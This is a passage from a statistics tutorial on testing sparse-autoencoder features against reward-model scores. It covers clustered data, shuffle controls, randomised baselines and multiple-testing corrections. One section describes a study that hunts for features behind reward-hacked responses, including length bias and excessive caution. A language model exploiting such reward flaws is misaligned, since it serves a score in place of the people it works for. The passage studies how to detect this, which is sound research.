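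The last row shows the most dangerous mistake, which is also the easiest to avoid. Each response has one score, so a researcher who makes each token a row of the table repeats that score 300 times, and $\rho_r$ is exactly 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 between a feature's activations at two tokens of the same response is then enough to invalidate the test. Pooling the activations into one number per response removes this problem, but it doesn't correct for dependence between responses that share a prompt.

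Pairs that share a response are also not independent. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, so 100 prompts give 4,500, and a test that treats these as independent comparisons counts each response nine times.

### Tests that respect the clusters

One fix is to subtract each prompt's average from both the feature and the score before correlating them. In the simple model above, this lowers the design effect for ten responses to 1.1. The correlation then measures whether the feature tracks the score among answers to the same prompt, rather than across all responses. This is usually the better measure for a reward model, since only comparisons between answers to the same prompt affect training.

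Clustered standard errors keep the original question. The ordinary test squares the product $a_i r_i$ for each response and adds up the squares to judge how much the total could vary. The clustered version adds up the products within each prompt first and squares afterwards:

$$S_g = \sum_{i \in g} a_i r_i, \qquad z = \frac{\sum_g S_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g S_g^2}}$$

where $g$ runs over prompts. If ten answers to one prompt all push the correlation the same way, they now count as one large push instead of ten separate pieces of evidence. There is a limit on what this test can find. A feature that fires on only three prompts has three terms of any size, so $z$ cannot get much above $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7. A feature must fire on about 11 prompts before it can pass at 0.001 at all.

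The third option is to shuffle the scores by whole prompts. The researcher assigns the ten scores from one prompt, as a block, to the ten responses of another. This breaks any link between feature and score but keeps the resemblance among the ten scores and among the ten activations within each prompt, so the shuffled correlations spread as widely as real null correlations do. Shuffling the responses one at a time destroys that resemblance and makes the null distribution much too narrow.

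In the clustered example, the careless screen at 0.001 returns about 2,740 hits. If the researcher shuffles whole prompts, the same screen still returns about 2,580, which shows that nearly all the original hits are false. If the researcher shuffles individual responses instead, it returns about 16, and the researcher wrongly concludes that fewer than 1% of the original hits are false.

### Measuring the false share by shuffling

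That comparison of counts is a general method that needs no formula for the design effect. A researcher runs the whole search on the real scores and counts the hits, then repeats it on several shuffled versions of the scores and averages the counts. If the real scores give 176 hits and the shuffled ones average 16, about 9% of the 176 hits are false. This estimate is slightly too high, because shuffling makes all 16,384 features null when 200 of them weren't, but here the difference is a fifth of a hit.

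Shuffling is cheap. The activations do not change, so each rerun only recomputes 16,384 correlations from a table already in memory.

Neuroscientists have used this method on a very similar problem. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the hippocampus of 16 mice exploring a box for about ten minutes at a time, and tested every neuron against 17 descriptions of behavior, such as position, speed and rearing. Like tokens in a response, neighbouring measurements in these recordings are not independent. The fluorescent signal that marks a neuron's activity takes a second or two to fade, and a mouse will probably be in the same place a second later, so neighbouring measurements are nearly identical. On synthetic recordings in which 5% of the neuron–behavior pairs were truly related, tests that treated each measurement as independent did hardly better than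 guessing, with only 6–13% of their detections being true.

The researchers fixed this by shifting the behavior in time by a random amount and moving whatever ran past the end of the recording to the start. Both signals still change slowly after the shift, but they are no longer aligned, much as shuffling whole prompts keeps the clusters intact. The researchers then tested the complete procedure on recordings where they knew there was nothing to find. In one test they shifted all the behavior by a quarter to three quarters of the recording, and in another they paired one mouse's neural activity with the behavior of a different mouse recorded on the same day.

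At a p-value threshold of 0.001, 1 null pair in 1,000 should pass. The actual rates were 5.1 per 1,000 in the shifted recordings and 6.4 in the mismatched ones. Most of the excess arose because the software tries 17 or 25 time delays between behavior and activity for each pair and keeps the one with the strongest association, without adjusting the p-value for this search. With the delay fixed at zero, the rates were 1.4 and 1.8.

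Searches for reward features involve the same kind of choices. A researcher might try last-token, averaged and summed activations, or several layers, and keep whichever gives the strongest hits. The p-value does not account for this extra search. Shuffling can, but only if each shuffled run also tries every option and keeps the one with the strongest hits.

Pospelov and colleagues also required a minimum effect of 0.04 bits of information above chance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. That cut the rates to 0.45 and 0.60 per 1,000, and they estimate that 2–3% of their 9,598 accepted pairs are false. They did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their threshold was somewhat wrong as a p-value, but this mattered little because they measured how many chance pairs passed it. For position and for head and body direction, however, the rate exceeded 1 per 1,000 in at least one of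 the checks.

A shuffle can test nulls other than the marginal one. Exchanging scores only among responses to the same prompt tests whether the feature tracks the score within prompts. Exchanging them only among responses of about equal length tests the confound-adjusted null, with length as the confound. This preserves the link between length and score, so a feature that tracks the score only because both follow length will do as well on the shuffled data as on the real data. With an unrestricted shuffle, that feature would count as a real hit.

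### Randomised networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a language model. It replaces all the weights in BERT, an older model for reading text, with random numbers and runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network. For each layer, it averages the activations over the sentence, extracts the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and correlates each component with whether the review is positive. Several components are significant at 0.05 even though the network is untrained.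 The paper deliberately does not correct for the number of tests, but says that either of two standard corrections, Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg, should remove these hits.

A simple probe trained on the same random network's activations also predicts the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple testing won't remove this result, because it reflects real information in the activations, not a fluke of the sample. The network gives the word "terrible" the same random vector every time, so its activations contain information about which words are in a sentence, and those words help predict its sentiment.

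To deal with this, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many randomised copies instead of with guessing. The researcher computes a statistic $T$, such as probe accuracy, for the trained network and for $B$ copies with new random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the trained network as one of the draws, which keeps the error rate correct for any $B$. It also means the p-value is never zero. The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

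The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT does much better than guessing, but none is distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers are distinguishable. The third task is to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name using Pythia-160m. Its randomised copies keep the word embeddings and randomise the remaining weights. The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowers this to about 38%, and the trained final layers explain clearly more than 38%.

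The test measures what training added. The paper points out that a layer that fails the test for parts of speech may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

This distinction matters even more for reward features. Suppose a researcher randomises a reward model's weights and correlates the resulting features with the scores of the original, trained model. Some of these features will respond to punctuation or common words, which are associated with high scores. Their correlations will hold up on new prompts, so they are true marginal hits. The control tests whether the trained features track the score better than random functions of the same text, so it bears on the claim that the reward model learned a feature in order to compute the score. A less drastic version uses the language model from which developers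 built the reward model, before any training on preferences, to show how much of the association reward training created.

*The Dead Salmons* sorts such failures into four kinds. Estimation error covers sampling noise and missing corrections. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, for example when the score depends on combinations of features but the researcher lists only single features. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth kind is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, such as treating a feature's correlation with the score as evidence that the reward model uses that feature.

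Shuffling deals with estimation error, and randomised networks deal with much of the mismatch, but neither addresses non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. Its example is a network that outputs 1 if either of two internal copies of the input is 1. An explanation that mentions either copy alone reproduces every output. The two near-duplicate URL features present a reward researcher with the same problem, and forcing each one on separately reveals that both matter.

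Labels don't help to tell trained networks from random ones either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with randomised weights. They automatically labelled a sample of features and tested whether each label predicted where its feature fires. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every input token with fresh random noise. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the problem seems to grow with model size.

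Features in the randomised networks tended to fire on one token or a few at every depth, while features in the trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. Even a well-labelled hit is therefore weaker evidence of learned computation if it fires on a single word than if it fires on many phrasings of the same idea.

### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. One baseline fixes the decoder, so every feature's direction is random. Another fixes the encoder weights, so a random projection determines which texts activate each feature. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets the decoder directions move but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more.

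The comparison on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per dictionary, looks bad for SAEs. The best baselines score close to fully trained SAEs on how well labels predict activation (0.87 against 0.90), how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment or profession (0.69 against 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50), and editing facts by changing features (0.73 against 0.72). The baselines reconstruct activations less accurately (0.79 against 0.85).

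But these figures come from different baselines, and the soft-frozen one is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any other direction that training moves it toward. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows substantial learning. The label and editing scores above both come from the soft-frozen baseline. With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score is 0.55 or 0.56, clearly below the trained SAE's 0.72.

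The result for predicting concepts is more reliable because it comes from the fully frozen decoder. It is also the closest to a reward screen, since the method picks the feature whose mean activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. The gap was larger in a later layer of the same model, where the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the frozen decoder 0.73. The trained SAE was significantly better at this task in 21 of the 30 comparisons that repeated training with three seeds. With three seeds per side, the other nine are weak evidence either way.

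Korznikov and colleagues conclude that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Here the chance comes from randomly drawing the directions, whereas the 809 false hits came from sampling error in the prompts. A random direction that happens to line up with sentiment will keep tracking sentiment in new text. If a random dictionary produced almost as many reward hits as a trained one, the hits could all be real associations, but the researcher would still have no reason to think that the SAE had found the units in which the reward model computes.

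| Control | Null hypothesis it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling whole prompts | The feature and the score are independent across prompts | Any confound |
| Shuffling within a prompt | They are unrelated among answers to the same prompt | Confounds within a prompt, such as length |
| Shuffling among responses of equal length | They are independent given length | Confounds other than length |
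| Randomised network | Trained features track the score no better than random functions of the text | Learned features that the score does not use |
| Random dictionary | Learned directions track the score no better than random ones in the same network | Confounds, and features the score does not use |

Other nulls suit other ways of choosing features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares sentiment features with synthetic decoys. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranks features by enrichment and does not treat passing the threshold as a result, because the ranking guarantees that the features will pass.

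### Has anyone measured it for reward features?

No published search for reward features appears to have measured its false share in the way that Pospelov and colleagues did for neurons.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the nearest attempt in *IR³*. They reconstruct a reward function from a chatbot's behavior, train an SAE on it, and look for features that contribute an unusually large amount to the reward of "hacked" responses, which score well for bad reasons. As a null control, they draw 1,000 random sets of ordinary responses, each the same size as the hacked set, and recompute every feature's contribution. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, they keep 22 features for a length bias and 19 for excessive caution.

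Sampling error is probably not the main danger in this design. The method requires a feature's average contribution on hacked responses to be at least two standard deviations above normal, where the standard deviation is measured across single responses. An average over 100 ordinary responses would vary by only about a tenth as much, so the threshold is about 20 standard errors above normal. But this comparison tests only whether the hacked responses resemble a random draw from the ordinary ones. If they also differ in topic or length, features for topic and length will pass the threshold.

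The paper's abstract reports a precision above 90% for identifying hacking features, which would mean that fewer than 10% of the identified features are false discoveries. But that figure comes from an experiment on classifying responses as hacked or not hacked, which did not test which of the 41 features are real.

Nagilla and colleagues ran a different set of controls on their search through 16,384 features. The features chosen for separating high-reward from low-reward solutions did so with a silhouette of 0.79, compared with 0.005 for the whole dictionary. Silhouette measures how distinct two clusters are, with a maximum of 1. When they repeated the analysis with a Llama Scope dictionary that was not trained on these data, no feature passed their cut-off. Three crude properties of a solution also separated the classes fairly well: its length, whether it closes its reasoning section, and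 whether it puts the answer in a box.

These controls are good evidence that the 0.79 reflects fitting to the sample and the completeness of the solutions, but they don't measure how many of the selected features would have been selected by chance. Shuffling the reward labels and repeating the selection would estimate that number. This would be easy because the SAE's training objective does not use the labels, so the researchers would not need to retrain it.

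## Controlling errors across thousands of tests

Shuffling the scores shows how many false hits to expect at a threshold the researcher has already picked. With multiple testing procedures, the researcher instead sets a limit on errors, and the procedure calculates the threshold. Some limits are much stricter than others, and the choice can change the number of hits threefold.

### Which errors to limit

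Let $V$ be the number of false hits and $R$ the total number of hits. The usual error rates are

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad k\text{-FWER} = P(V \ge k), \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery, and the k-FWER is the probability of $k$ or more. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average false discovery proportion over repetitions of the study, where a study with no discoveries counts as zero.

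A paper whose main claim is that one particular feature tracks the reward needs FWER control, because a single false positive would invalidate that claim. If the researcher found the feature by searching 16,384 features, the correction has to cover all of them. A feature chosen before anyone looked at the data needs no correction.

False positives matter less in a list of leads. Someone who plans to follow up 150 hits with further experiments can accept about 15 false ones, so an FDR of 10% is fine. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) applies FDR control to directions in a network's activations. It compares the problem to genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes and expect nearly all of them to be irrelevant.

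Controlling the k-FWER, the probability of at least $k$ false discoveries, is less strict than controlling the FWER. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, proposed it because FWER control over tens of thousands of tests makes any individual effect unlikely to be detected. It suits researchers who can tolerate a fixed number of errors. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, points out that a procedure that picks $k-1$ arbitrary features and no others controls the k-FWER, however large their p-values. 4-FWER control therefore doesn't guarantee that any hit in a list of three is real, and it guarantees only two real hits in a list of five.

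### Three procedures on ten p-values

The Bonferroni procedure keeps every feature whose p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. On average, at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$ null features meet that threshold, so the probability that at least one does is also at most $\alpha$. This holds no matter how the features are correlated.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), from 1995, controls the FDR at a chosen level $q$:

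1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $iq/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which the p-value is within its limit, and keep the features with the $i$ smallest p-values.

BH works much like the shuffling estimate. A threshold $t$ lets through at most about $mt$ null features, so if it gives $R$ hits, the share of false hits is at most roughly $mt/R$. BH uses the largest $t$ for which this estimate is at most $q$.

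The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY), from 2001, uses the same steps with $q$ divided by $H_m = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. This smaller level controls the false discovery rate under any form of dependence between the tests.

Here are all three on ten p-values, with $\alpha = q = 0.1$ and $H_{10} = 2.93$:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | BH limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
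| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |

Bonferroni keeps 2 features, BH keeps 6 and BY keeps 1. BH keeps every feature up to the last p-value that is within its limit, so it can keep a feature whose own p-value is over the limit for its rank. If the fifth p-value had been 0.055, above its limit of 0.05, BH would still have kept that feature because the sixth p-value is within its limit.

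BY keeps fewer features than Bonferroni here, despite its weaker target, because its limit exceeds Bonferroni's only at ranks above $H_m$. That starts at the third rank in this example and at the eleventh in a dictionary of 16,384 features. BY is therefore a poor choice for a search that will produce only a handful of hits.

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni while keeping the same error guarantee. After each hit, it divides $\alpha$ by the number of features remaining, so the limits here are 0.1/10, 0.1/9, 0.1/8 and so on, and it keeps 3 features. The gain is tiny in a large dictionary, since 59 hits out of 16,384 features barely change the divisor.

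### The same procedures on a full dictionary

Take again the search in which 200 of 16,384 features are real, and suppose each real one has a true correlation of 0.13 with the score. With 1,000 independent responses, the procedures would return about this many hits:

| Procedure | p-value threshold | Real hits | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, FWER 5% | 0.000003 | 59 | 0.05 |
| Bonferroni-style 5-FWER, 5% | 0.000015 | 85 | 0.25 |
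| BY, FDR 10% | 0.00007 | 111 | 1 |
| BH, FDR 10% | 0.0011 | 161 | 18 |

The 5-FWER row uses the simplest such procedure in Hemerik's text, which keeps p-values up to $k\alpha/m$. For BY, $H_m$ is now about 10.3. Dividing $q$ by it loses 50 real hits, and the false share is near 1%, though the researcher was willing to accept 10%.

### Estimating how many features are null

BH is slightly cautious because it treats all $m$ features as null. If a share $\pi_0$ of them are, its FDR with independent tests is $\pi_0 q$. John Storey's method estimates $\pi_0$ from the large p-values, which come almost entirely from null features. A null p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so for a cut-off $\lambda$, often 0.5,

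$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\#\{p_j > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}$$

Two of the ten p-values above exceed 0.5, which gives $2/5 = 0.4$. The researcher can then run BH at $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The list stays the same here because the seventh p-value, 0.2, is still above its limit, which rises only to 0.175.

In the dictionary with 200 real features, the estimate would be about 0.99 and the correction would make almost no difference. With 2,000 real features, the estimate would be about 0.88 and the correction would loosen the level by 14%.

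The estimate is more interesting as a direct measure of how many features track the score, which strongly affects the false share of any list, but it isn't precise enough for that. Even if all the features were independent, its standard error would be about 130 features, so it could not reliably distinguish 200 real features from 20. Any fault in the p-values also affects the estimate. If ten similar responses per prompt were treated as independent, as in the earlier clustered example, the estimate would fall to about 0.45 and suggest that more than half the dictionary tracks the score.

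### Shuffling for the largest statistic

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features overlap, because it counts ten near-copies of a feature as ten separate chances of an error. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's method uses shuffling to account for the overlap. The researcher first standardises each feature's statistic, for example by dividing a correlation by its standard error, and takes its absolute value. Like the permutation test on steering features, the method then records the largest statistic from each shuffle, in this case for 1,000 shuffles of whole prompts. It keeps every feature whose statistic in the unshuffled data exceeds 95% of those maxima.

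A false hit can occur only if the largest statistic among the null features crosses the threshold. Every feature is null in the shuffled data, so the maximum over all features there is at least as large as the maximum over the truly null ones. This keeps the FWER at or below about 5%. The argument assumes that the null features are unrelated to the score jointly as well as individually.

If the dictionary consisted of 1,638 groups of ten near-identical features, the correlation needed for a hit with 1,000 responses would drop from 0.148 to about 0.132. This would raise the chance of detecting a feature with a true correlation of 0.13 from 29% to 48%.

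Using the maximum also takes far fewer shuffles, because a thousand are enough. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.000003, and a shuffling test with $B$ shuffles cannot give one below $1/(B+1)$. A researcher who computed each feature's p-value by shuffling would therefore need more than 327,000 shuffles before any feature could pass.

### When Benjamini–Hochberg holds up under correlation

If two features are both unrelated to the score, their sample correlations with the score are correlated with each other, by the same amount as the features are. So two URL features that correlate at 0.99 will nearly always pass or fail their tests together.

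BH controls the FDR if the tests are independent, or if they satisfy positive regression dependence on the null features (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that a larger p-value for any null feature never makes the other p-values tend to be smaller. For one-sided tests with bell-curve statistics, it is enough that every null statistic has a nonnegative correlation with every other statistic, as Lei (2026) notes in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*

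SAE features don't meet the PRDS condition, which rules out even small negative correlations. Two features that each fire on 1% of responses and never on the same one have a correlation of about −0.01. A TopK dictionary also keeps only the k strongest activations, so one feature can displace another. Most screens are also two-sided, because nobody knows in advance whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and for two-sided tests even positive correlations don't guarantee PRDS.

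For about twenty years, statisticians believed that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, however those statistics were correlated. Dobriban (2026) published a counterexample, found by GPT-5.6 Pro in about 90 minutes, in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*. In the counterexample, 96% of the features are null and every statistic depends partly on one shared random factor. When that factor is strongly negative, the null statistics move away from zero and the non-null statistics get stronger. The additional true discoveries loosen the BH threshold just when more null statistics are close to it. At $q = 0.01$, the FDR exceeds 0.0104.

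That excess is very small. Lei constructed worse cases, in which the FDR at $q = 0.1$ is about 0.121 for two-sided tests and 0.152 for one-sided tests. As a multiple of $q$, the excess grows slowly but without limit as $q$ shrinks. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) shows that with a fixed number of one-sided tests, the excess can persist at small $q$ only if a null statistic is almost perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, with another statistic. SAE dictionaries contain near-duplicates, so this result doesn't rule out the problem for them.

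Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, prove that the FDR cannot keep growing with the number of tests if correlations fade with the distance between tests in some ordering. In their simulations at $q = 0.1$, with up to about a million tests, the FDR stayed between 0.09 and 0.11. The proven bound in those settings is about 0.97 or higher, so the simulations are more informative than the bound. The theorem suits genes along a chromosome better than SAE features, whose order in the dictionary is arbitrary. It also doesn't cover cases where all the tests share a common factor, and response length could easily be such a factor if the researcher sums activations over tokens.

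So BH isn't guaranteed to control the false discovery rate for SAE features, but its known failures are mild compared with BY's tenfold correction. BH seems better for producing a list of features to investigate. A researcher who needs a guarantee under any dependence between tests can use BY, or the e-value version of BH, which *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) applies to many concepts at once.

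A bigger worry is that the FDR is an average across studies. Suppose the statistics of every pair of null features correlate at 0.1 because of some shared factor, and the 200 real features are unaffected by it. BH at 10% still has an FDR of about 10%. But less than 7% of the list is false in half of all studies, and more than 24% is false in one study in 20. False hits lengthen the list, which loosens the threshold and lets in more false hits. A researcher who runs the study once cannot tell from the list whether its share of false hits is low or high.

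### What belongs in the family

The family is the set of tests to which the error rate applies. It should include every test that could have produced a finding for the paper, even those from unreported runs.

Searching 32 layers with three pooling rules and two dictionaries of 32,768 features each requires 6,291,456 tests. Even with this many tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold only modestly. With 1,000 responses, the correlation needed for a hit is 0.152 for a single run of 32,768 tests and 0.182 for all 192 runs together. The maximum-statistic method will usually allow a lower threshold, because summed and averaged activations of the same feature are strongly correlated.

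With FDR control, how much power is lost by adding more runs depends on where the real features are. If the extra runs have the same proportion of real features as the original one, the threshold hardly changes. If all 200 real features are in one layer and the other 31 layers of 16,384 features each contain none, one BH run over all the layers finds about 88 of them, down from 161 when BH is run on that layer alone.

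Running BH separately in each layer avoids that loss, but in a layer with no reward features, BH at 10% still returns at least one hit 10% of the time. About three of the 31 empty layers will therefore seem to contain reward features, and a paper that maps where reward information sits in the network would report them. Because such a paper makes claims about layers, the family of tests has to span all the layers.

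How to pool results across rules also depends on the unit of the claim. If the paper will list features, and a feature counts as a hit under any of three rules, the researcher can multiply the smallest of each feature's three p-values by three, then run BH on the resulting p-values, one per feature.

A researcher can legitimately drop features that never fire in the sample, because that decision doesn't use the scores. Keeping the 100 features with the strongest correlations and then correcting for only 100 tests is invalid. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0005, and about 8 null features in a dictionary of 16,384 would have p-values below that by chance.

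### Choosing five features from the list

An FDR of 10% applies to the whole list of hits, and the proportion of false hits can be much higher in part of it. Suppose a reward model favours length, and 500 features in the dictionary track length in addition to the 200 real ones from the running example. BH at 10% returns about 750 hits, of which 72 are false. The researcher then sets aside the 500 length features because the length effect is already known. Of the 250 or so hits that remain, 28% are false, because the easily detected length features loosened the threshold for all the others.

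Picking five attractive features for a figure can do more damage. In the original list of 179 hits, 18 are false. A false hit is a roughly random feature, so it could easily have a surprising label, while many real hits will be unsurprising. If half of the false hits look surprising and only one in 20 of the real ones does, there are about 17 surprising hits, and 9 of them are false. FWER control doesn't have this weakness, because if a list has no false hits, neither does any selection from it.

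Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari's method gives a guarantee for any set of features the researcher selects, even after seeing the results. It builds on closed testing, which Hemerik explains in detail. Closed testing starts by testing, for every set of features, the hypothesis that all features in the set are null. The Simes test, for example, rejects a set of size $s$ if its $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/s$ for some $i$. Closed testing then rejects a set only if the test also rejects every larger set that contains it.

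For any selection of features, the size of its largest subset that closed testing does not reject is an upper bound on the number of false hits in the selection. This works because, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the test for the set of all truly null features does not reject that set. Closed testing then rejects none of its subsets either, including the one made up of the selection's false hits. The same event covers every possible selection, so the bounds all hold at once. In principle there are $2^m - 1$ sets to test, but shortcuts avoid testing each one.

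For the ten p-values with $\alpha = 0.1$, the method guarantees that at least three of BH's six hits are real. If the researcher picks only three of those six hits, the ones with p-values 0.028, 0.045 and 0.058, the method does not guarantee that any of them are real.

In the dictionary example, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that at least about 90 of the 179 BH hits are real. The true number is 161, and the guarantee is lower because it must hold for any set of hits the researcher chooses. If the researcher chose five hits with p-values below 0.000003, the method would guarantee all five, but it would guarantee none of five hits with p-values around 0.0005. The Simes test requires some restriction on how the p-values depend on each other, although Hemerik considers the test usually valid in practice. Bonferroni tests work under any dependence, but with them the method guarantees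 only the features that Holm's procedure would keep.

### Carlson's framework for thousands of SAE concepts

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, designed a complete procedure for testing about 10,000 SAE features with k-FWER control. The purpose is economics, for instance to find how a treatment changes what people write in a survey, but the statistical problem is nearly the same as in a search for reward features. It has four steps:

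1. Run each text through a language model with a ready-made SAE, and record a 1 for every feature that fires on any token and a 0 for the rest.
2. State a hypothesis for each feature, such as that it appears equally often in the treatment and control groups. Regression coefficients with control variables also work.
3. Test all the hypotheses together with a procedure that limits the probability of $k$ or more false hits.
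4. Label each hit in the usual way, but only from texts in the study, then check on held-out texts whether a second model can use the label to predict where the feature is present.

The third step extends a procedure from Romano and Wolf (2007), in *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing*. Let $X_{ij}$ be the contribution of text $i$ to the statistic for feature $j$. The computer draws one random number $\xi_i$ from a standard bell curve for each text and forms

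$$S_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,(X_{ij} - \bar X_j)$$

for every feature. Since all features share the same $\xi_i$, the simulated statistics have the same correlations as the real ones. The computer records the $k$-th largest absolute value, repeats this many times, and uses the 95th percentile as the threshold. With $k=1$ this is much like the Westfall–Young method. If at least $k$ features pass, the procedure recomputes the threshold with most of them removed and tests the remainder again, until nothing new passes.

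The framework assumes that the texts are independent draws and that nobody used them to build the SAE. The features must vary in the population and cannot have extremely heavy tails. Under these assumptions, Carlson proves that the error rate is correct in the limit of large samples, even if the number of features $p$ grows almost exponentially with the number of texts $n$. The proof requires $\log^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero and $k$ to stay small.

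With 758 texts and 5,420 features, $\log^5(pn)/n$ is about 1,080, which is far from the limit. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem alone gives little assurance for a study of this size. Carlson's placebo test is more convincing. It assigns the treatment labels at random and runs the procedure with larger and larger $k$ to find where it starts returning more hits than it should. In one application, this happened only when $k$ was above 1,700.

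Carlson reanalysed four sets of texts from published experiments, at $\alpha = 0.05$. In the last column, 5-FWER control allows at most four false hits with 95% confidence:

| Experiment | Texts | Features tested | Hits, FWER | Hits, 5-FWER | Guaranteed real under 5-FWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 158 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 13 |
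| Judging a stranger's political tweet | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Writing a work email with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 | 124 |

In the first experiment, some participants read that pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation, and everyone later explained inflation in their own words. The original researchers hand-coded the answers for 16 themes and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. A feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much. The search also found increases in features for greed and for Biden taking office, which the hand-coding had missed. With a Bonferroni correction, the search would have returned 97 significant features.

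The news experiment is the best evidence for the looser error rate. Its three hits under FWER control were uninformative; one was the word "a" or "an" before "result". The 17 hits under 5-FWER control included features for supply and demand, consumer spending and labour shortages. Allowing more errors doesn't always help. In Hemerik's example with 279 predictors of house prices, moving from Bonferroni to 5-FWER control increases the hits from 36 to 37, but the number guaranteed to be real falls from 36 to 33.

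Carlson gives several reasons for not using the FDR. When there are far more features than texts, the available guarantees for FDR control require weak dependence between the tests, and nobody can safely assume either that or PRDS for SAE features. BY protects against the worst possible dependence, so it loses more power than the simulation, which estimates the actual dependence from the data. Controlling the FDR also limits only the average share of discoveries that are false, and the share in a particular study may be far higher. Carlson also objects to knockoffs, the synthetic decoys that test conditional nulls, because they determine which hypotheses are tested and require assumptions about how the features are distributed.

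With k-FWER control, a researcher can also limit the share of false hits in a particular list. If at most four of the 162 hits are false, the false share is at most 2.5%. Carlson shows how to extend such a list while keeping the false share below a chosen limit. For example, the researcher could add the next 13 features to the 162 and still be 95% confident that no more than 10% are false. The 17 hits from the news experiment cannot meet that 10% limit, because four errors would be 24% of the list.

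For a reward model, the score would take the place of the treatment. If the data contain several responses to each prompt, all responses to the same prompt must share one random number $\xi$. Reward scores are not assigned at random as the treatments in Carlson's experiments were, so a hit would only be an association rather than a causal effect. The researcher would also need to control for length, because a feature has more chances to fire in a long response.

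## Testing whether a feature adds information beyond the others

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite sources. One feature fires on citations and correlates with the score at 0.3. Another fires on years such as "2019", which appear mostly inside citations, so it correlates with the citation feature at 0.7. Even if the reward model doesn't use years, the year feature will correlate with the score at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which with 1,000 independent responses is 6.6 standard errors from zero. Bonferroni and BH would both correctly keep it, because they test the marginal null and the association is real.

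The conditional null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about the score once the other features are known. This is true of the year feature, which does not predict the score among answers with the same citation activation.

Conditional tests can also find features that marginal tests miss. Suppose a reward model lowers the score whenever the prompt and response are in different languages, and half of the prompts and, independently, half of the responses are in French. Neither "prompt in French" nor "response in French" correlates with the score on its own, but together they determine whether the penalty applies.

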